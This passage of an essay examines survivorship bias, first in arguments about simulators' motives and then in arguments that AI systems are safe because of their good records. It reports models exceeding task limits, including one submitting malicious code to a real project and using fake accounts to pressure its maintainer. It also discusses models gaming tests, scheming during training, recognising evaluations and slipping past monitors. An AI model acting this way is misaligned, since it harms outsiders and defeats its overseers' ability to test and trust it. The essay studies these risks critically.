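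There is also a selection effect on the creators. If kind civilisations refuse to make worlds like ours, then only civilisations that did not refuse create the simulated people in them. Even if Facal is right about most civilisations, the few that make these worlds would be unusually callous.

His evidence for a widening moral circle has weaknesses too. It comes from one species, and part of it is Pinker's account of the decline of war, which Cirillo and Taleb dispute. If we are in a simulation, we may also learn little about the simulators from human history. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* raises the same difficulty about computing power, since everything we know about the limits of computers comes from observing our own world.

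### Creators with a use for humans

Some writers on internet forums infer from the mixture of good and bad in the world that our creator needs us for something but isn't trying to serve us. In a short story on the forum LessWrong, written for a contest to imitate another user's style, the narrator assumes that a superintelligent AI is running our world. The narrator reasons that the AI isn't arranging the world according to human values, since this isn't heaven, or working against them, since it isn't the worst possible hell. But the AI bothered to simulate humans, so we must matter to it somehow. The narrator guesses that the original humans told the AI to give them what humanity would want on reflection. To find out what that was, the AI simulated a great many human worlds, including ours, and the original humans lived happily ever after.

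On this account, the AI was aligned with the people who built it and used everyone else as research material. A creator can be benevolent towards others but not towards us, and we could not tell from our record whether its benevolence includes us.

The narrator also claims that it would be an extraordinary coincidence to be blogging on an AI forum just before superintelligence arrives, unless the simulation hypothesis were true. A commenter called this hindsight bias. The commenter added that such deductions rest on very little data because we can't observe other worlds, so people end up relying on their sense of what is elegant, which tends towards wishful thinking. The commenter also described the post as religious doctrine.

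In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) think that our world is probably run by a "paperclip maximiser", an AI that pursues some goal of no value to humans and is indifferent to suffering. As it spreads through space it may meet rival AIs, so it simulates many biological species to see what kinds of AI they build. Miller and Turchin expect reckless species to appear in these simulations more often than sensible ones, because AIs that share their makers' values vary less than those that don't, and the simulator therefore needs fewer samples of them. They predict that the simulation will end or reset once we lose control to an AI or make sure that we never build one. In a follow-up, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, they ask the AI to keep the simulation running.

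They acknowledge that the simulator might be able to predict its rivals without simulating anyone, or with simulations too crude to contain conscious people. Commenters added that an AI with good values would also want to know about its rivals, and that modelling every butterfly is a wasteful way to find out what kind of AI humans will build. Others proposed that our simulators are trying to solve philosophy, running a prison, or testing how we treat weaker creatures.

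Miller and Turchin also treat too many things as evidence for their hypothesis. They say the complexity of our world fits it because the simulator needs an accurate model, and that the simplicity of our world's physical laws fits it because simple laws save computing power. They admit that the second point counts against the first.

### What each kind of simulator predicts

The forum writers reason from the world's mix of good and bad much as Hume's Philo did, but they conclude that the creator has some interest in us. Whether that mix supports their conclusion depends on what we assume about the alternatives.

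| Simulator | Motive that makes a mixed world unlikely | Motive that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Making everyone as happy as possible | Creating every kind of life worth living, after making the happiest ones |
| Indifferent | Studying how planets form, and stopping before life appears | Comparing universes with different laws, whatever evolves in them |
| Malevolent | Causing as much pain as possible | Watching people lose what they love |
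| Merely curious | Finding out how minds cope with constant agony | Finding out how a history like ours turns out |

Philosophy Bear suggests a second benevolent motive. A simulator with vast computing power might run out of sufficiently different happy lives to create and move on to lives with some misery, perhaps followed by a pleasant afterlife. The worlds we couldn't see would then include many better than ours, whereas the sailors missing from the temple wall had done worse than the survivors. Philosophy Bear also imagines a researcher who would lose funding for a simulation if it contained only bliss, and who tells us that the choice was between these lives and none.

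Suppose a curious simulator who wants to study histories like ours produces a mixed world with probability 0.8, and a benevolent one who wants everyone to be happy does so with probability 0.02. Living in a mixed world then favours the curious simulator by 40 to 1. But if the benevolent simulator has Philosophy Bear's motive, its probability might also be 0.8, which would reduce the ratio to 1 to 1. Someone who thinks 10% of benevolent simulators have that motive, and that the rest want everyone to be happy, should put the ratio at about 8 to 1.

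We could narrow the range by looking for suffering that serves none of these purposes. A benevolent researcher who needed our history to run its course could still dull the pain of someone dying alone, since that would hardly affect anything else. Interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love* suggests that a loving overseer might hide its influence to spare our pride. That could explain why we see no miracles, but not why the pain continues.

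A defender of the simulators can say that the people who seem to suffer are not conscious. In the discussion of Miller and Turchin's post, one participant answered that they were in chronic pain as they typed and were as sure of the pain as of being conscious, though they conceded that nobody else could be certain of it. People in pain therefore have somewhat better evidence against a benevolent simulator than people who only read about that pain.

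Evidence about the simulators' motives could also come from outside the record. Philosophy Bear suggests that if our simulators are descendants of people like us, we can estimate their behavior by asking what we would do with the same power. Chalmers notes that people now run simulations for science, engineering and prediction. These simulations benefit the people who run them, but they are a poor guide to how anyone would treat simulated people who could suffer, since presumably nothing in today's weather models can suffer.

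## The good record of AI systems

Engineers can test an AI system before its release, which nobody can do with a simulator, and log what it does afterwards. People who feel confident about AI often argue from a good record. Some point to earlier inventions that frightened people and turned out to be safe. Others point out that AI systems have mostly behaved well, and conclude that the systems have good goals. Survivorship bias affects the two arguments differently.

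### Feared inventions that turned out safe

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen traces the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Andreessen grants that fire can burn down cities, but says it also became the foundation of civilisation. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a public debate that year. He cited Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and the belief that train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 km/h. When another speaker, Yoshua Bengio, said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

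In a 2023 internet forum post, a critic reconstructs the argument as follows: people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, and so people probably overestimate its risks. The critic objects that the examples given, which are fire, writing, printing, trains and computers, all turned out to be safe enough to keep. They leave out airships, some pesticides and certain food additives that caused cancer. People do overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe, but this tells us about AI only if we already know that AI is one of them. The critic adds that a bad argument for safety does not show that AI is dangerous, and that someone could use airships to make an equally bad argument for danger.

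The missing technologies are much easier to find than the drowned sailors, since many people remember the *Hindenburg*. The fault is closer to the habit Bacon described of overlooking contrary cases. A historian could correct it by listing every technology that drew serious warnings when it was new and counting how many of the warnings were right. The list would include leaded petrol, which public-health experts warned against in 1925 and drivers could still buy for their cars in at least one country until 2021.

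Even a full count of past warnings about inventions might not be reassuring. If nine in ten were false alarms, that would be good news about a food additive, which a government can ban, but much less comforting about an invention that might kill everyone. The count would also mix warnings that an invention would harm memory or breathing with warnings of extinction. It couldn't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

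### When people can learn by trial and error

A commenter replied to the critic that people made technologies safe by building, failing and trying again, so the safe ones are not a lucky sample. Most machines can go wrong in far more ways than they can go right. Engines, for example, set fire to every kind of vehicle until engineers learned to prevent it, and vehicles still carry firewalls and fire suppression systems. The commenter gave "you burn down Chicago" as the worst result of such failures.

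This is a better argument than LeCun's, because it explains why so many technologies ended up safe. For it to apply to AI, people would have to survive the failures, notice them, and be able to change the next design. The commenter accepts that deception by an AI system would make failures harder to notice, and that the method would not work on a system that could kill or disempower people before they had time to react. The critic answers that we can't assume AI is one of the technologies that people were able to improve this way.

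Suppose developers build 50 designs, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault. If people can recover from 99% of faults, they have a 95% chance of getting through all 50 designs. If they can recover from only half, the chance is about 8%. Those who did get through would probably remember a few faults they had fixed in time, and might well credit their method.

### What passing a test shows

A different filter affects the evidence from an AI system's own behaviour. A system is aligned if its goals match human interests, not merely if it has produced good results so far. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to raise its score on chosen tasks. They then test it, and if it does badly they can retrain it or withhold it. The public therefore mostly encounters models that have passed these tests, whether or not their goals match human interests.

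How much we can learn from a pass depends on what developers do with the models that fail. Suppose they have 1,000 models, half of them aligned, and that aligned models pass the test 95% of the time and misaligned ones 20% of the time. On the first attempt, 475 aligned models and 100 misaligned ones pass.

| What developers do with the 425 failures | Aligned models released | Misaligned models released | Share aligned |
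|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 475 | 100 | 83% |
| Retrain them, which corrects every bad goal | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Retrain them, which corrects half of the bad goals | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Retrain them, which changes only how they behave in the test | 500 | 500 | 50% |

In every row, the public sees only models that passed. Discarding the models that fail raises the aligned share from 50% to 83%, so it does not weaken the inference. Retraining does weaken it when a model learns to pass without changing its goals. Outsiders can seldom tell which row describes their situation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

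### Good behaviour that depends on a mistake

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described suboptimality alignment, in which a misaligned system behaves as intended only because of some error or limitation in how it pursues a different goal. Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It keeps the room clean because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it collects ceases to exist. If it learns that the dirt is still there, it will have no reason to go on cleaning.

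The owner could watch this robot for a year without learning anything about its goal, because an aligned robot would clean just as well. Each clean floor therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Russell's chicken was safe until the farmer had a reason to kill it, but this robot's good record ends when it learns more, which its owner would normally welcome. Showing the robot a full dust bag would be a more useful test than watching it clean for another year.

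Selection can also remove bad goals. If some training rooms have a full dust bag in plain view, the robot will stop cleaning there, its score will fall, and further training may replace its goal with a better one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers a harder case, a model that performs well in training to gain power later. Such a model has to do extra reasoning about how good performance serves its real goal, which may lower its score. If so, training would favour models that simply do the task. Developers may be able to strengthen this pressure.

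Carlsmith nevertheless put the chance of such scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme. One reason is that a wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well if performing well is a good way to gain power, and training can remove a goal only if that goal affects the score.

Selection continues after release, because people maintain and copy the systems they find useful. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a competition between AI systems that use some of their resources to help people and systems that use everything to copy themselves. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying. But systems that share software and hardware can all fail together, and people may restore the helpful ones first, so selection can favour helpfulness. The advantage disappears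 if people can't tell which systems have helped them, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

We can't infer the goals of any existing AI system from Lo and Zhao's model, but it gives us reason to doubt that AI systems will stay helpful once they no longer depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same concern.

### How small a mismatch is safe

Even good training may leave a slight difference between a system's goals and ours. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks how much difference we could tolerate in a very powerful system. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number N of possible states, and people give each state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the AI system assigns the same values as people to all but at most a fraction β of the states. The system then steers the world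 towards the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call its values catastrophic if, with unlimited power, it would steer the world to the worst state by human standards.

They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can satisfy the guarantee whenever β is at least 1/N, so a mismatch about a single state can be enough. If people regard M of the states as perfect, and use at least three different values overall, the threshold rises to (M + 1)/N, because a catastrophic system would also have to disagree with them about every state they regard as perfect.

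In one example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. An AI system could agree about the first three outcomes but give the crash a value of 1. It would then agree with people about 75% of the outcomes and still aim for the worst one.

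A system like this can have a good record while it is weak. Cross and colleagues describe one kind of optimiser that brings about state x with probability

p(x)e^(kg(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(kg(y)),

where p is the probability of a state before the system acts, g is the value the system gives it, k is the system's optimising power, and the sum runs over all the states. Suppose that without the system a crash happens once in 10,000 times and the other three outcomes are equally likely.

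| Optimising power (k) | Both trains go straight | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 87% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 96% | 4% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |

Between the first row and the second, the railway's managers would see the service improve greatly. The crash rate would rise sevenfold, but from such a low level that they could easily miss the increase. Testing the system's values directly would not help much on a larger railway. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a tester who tried 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a single bad one.

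Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously, where the system's values may differ from ours by more than some tolerance only in a small fraction of cases. However strict this condition is, catastrophic values can always satisfy it by matching ours nearly everywhere, with a narrow spike at the worst point.

In a third version, the system cares about everything people care about but trades the goods off differently. An AI system that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still serve as many meals as possible while satisfying no one. The outcome in this version can be no worse than the worst state in which having more of one good would require giving up some of another.

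These proofs show that misaligned values could pass, but Cross and colleagues stress that the proofs don't show how likely this is. The system with the spike is not a natural result of training, and the researchers expect that under a strict condition the most natural values would be well aligned. The proofs mean we can't assume that real training never produces misaligned values that pass, but we would need to know how often it does to calculate how strongly a pass favours alignment.

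### The people whose preferences count

Developers often train models on human judgements, for instance by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that these judgements are a selected sample. Suppose that 30% of users like flattering answers and 70% dislike them, but that those who like them are five times as likely to leave a rating. About 68% of the ratings will then come from users who like flattery, and collecting more ratings in the same way would not change that share.

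A model trained on such ratings could pass every test based on them and still serve most users badly. Rodemann and colleagues prefer to align models with explicit principles, or to correct them after training, when the effects of a correction are easier to see. But the people who write the principles are a much smaller and less typical group than the people who leave ratings. Survey statisticians can often correct for missing respondents if they know who is missing, much as Wald corrected for the missing planes.

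Rodemann and colleagues also compare the problem to the observation selection effect in cosmology, since human judgements cover only what humans can perceive and find useful. This limit may matter for a system meant to make scientific discoveries. It is a weaker objection to a system meant to serve human interests, because human judgements are then the relevant evidence.

### Low risk from limited capabilities

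AI companies argue from track records too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in its current ones. The report also argues from experiments with deliberately adversarial training and from tests of the models themselves. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

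METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

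If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about the models' goals. The models may be aligned, they may have goals that conflict with ours but lack the ability to do much about them, or they may behave badly only in situations that nobody has tested. We would expect no catastrophe yet under any of these explanations, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1.

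An assurance based on limited capabilities also holds only while those capabilities stay limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate danger, that AI systems might take over much of AI research. METR again agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low catastrophic risk in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

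### Fewer attacks, or more recognised tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network, and the test was connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

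Mythos 5 had stated during the attack that the people it targeted were simulated. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with no internet connection. They restarted the model just before the attack and edited its notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they let it continue working, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

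Testing Mythos 5 only with questions would therefore have given a much better impression of it than giving it work to do. Most of the other models were inconsistent in the same way, but less so. Of the seven models the researchers tested in the replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 more simulated scenarios of this kind. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it didn't try.

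| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
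| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 seems to have scored well largely because it was unable to finish. Later, more capable GPT models did attempt delivery. GPT-5.5's case resembles that of the cleaning robot, whose good behaviour depended on a limitation. However, a model's stated reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted.

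The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 may mean that Anthropic improved the models' goals. But the later models also noted much more often that they might be in a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

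Suppose that Mythos 5.1 would attack in none of the scenarios it recognised as tests and in 60% of those it took for ordinary work, which was Mythos 5's overall rate. Recognition alone would then explain its 0.3% attack rate only if it recognised 99.5% of the scenarios as tests. If it recognised fewer, something else must also have lowered the rate. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the runs in which it mentions one gives only a lower limit on how many it recognised.

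Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that attacks because it has correctly noticed that nothing around it is real might behave better in the real world. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. This excuse is weaker for Mythos 5, which in July called its targets simulated when they were real people.

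### Reporting the failures

Optimists can fairly say that survivorship bias is a much smaller problem for AI systems than for planets or universes. When a model attacks a software project, the maintainer and the testers can still report it, and they usually have a transcript of what the model did. The chance that a failure is seen (s) could be close to 1 for nearly all the failures that today's systems can cause, if people look for them and publish what they find.

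Full records also give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Readers of a news story about one attack could not have told whether Mythos 5 breaks the rules in one run in five or one in a million. The figure of nine in 43 puts the rate at about one in five, at least for tests like AISI's.

Searching properly for incidents takes some effort. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts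 and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. This turned up the same four cases and no others as serious.

The wider search guards against survivorship bias in the same way as the fund studies that counted closed funds. Most of the 481 million transcripts offered Claude no opportunity to break into a real system, so the search does not show that it does so once in 120 million opportunities. The first search, with three cases in 141,000, is a better guide to the rate. The result of the wider search also depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident.

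Companies can also filter the record by deciding what to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help its competitors. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

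Incident reports are most useful if developers don't train on all of them. Once a company has trained a model to behave well in a replay of the July incident, good behaviour in that replay is weaker evidence about the model's goals, for the same reason that passing a test after retraining is weaker evidence. A company could avoid this by training on some incidents and keeping others as tests.

A complete count of small failures can also warn of larger ones. On the imaginary railway, anyone who counted the crashes would have seen them become seven times as common while the service was still improving. But even a complete count would give no warning about a system that behaved well until it was able to do serious damage.
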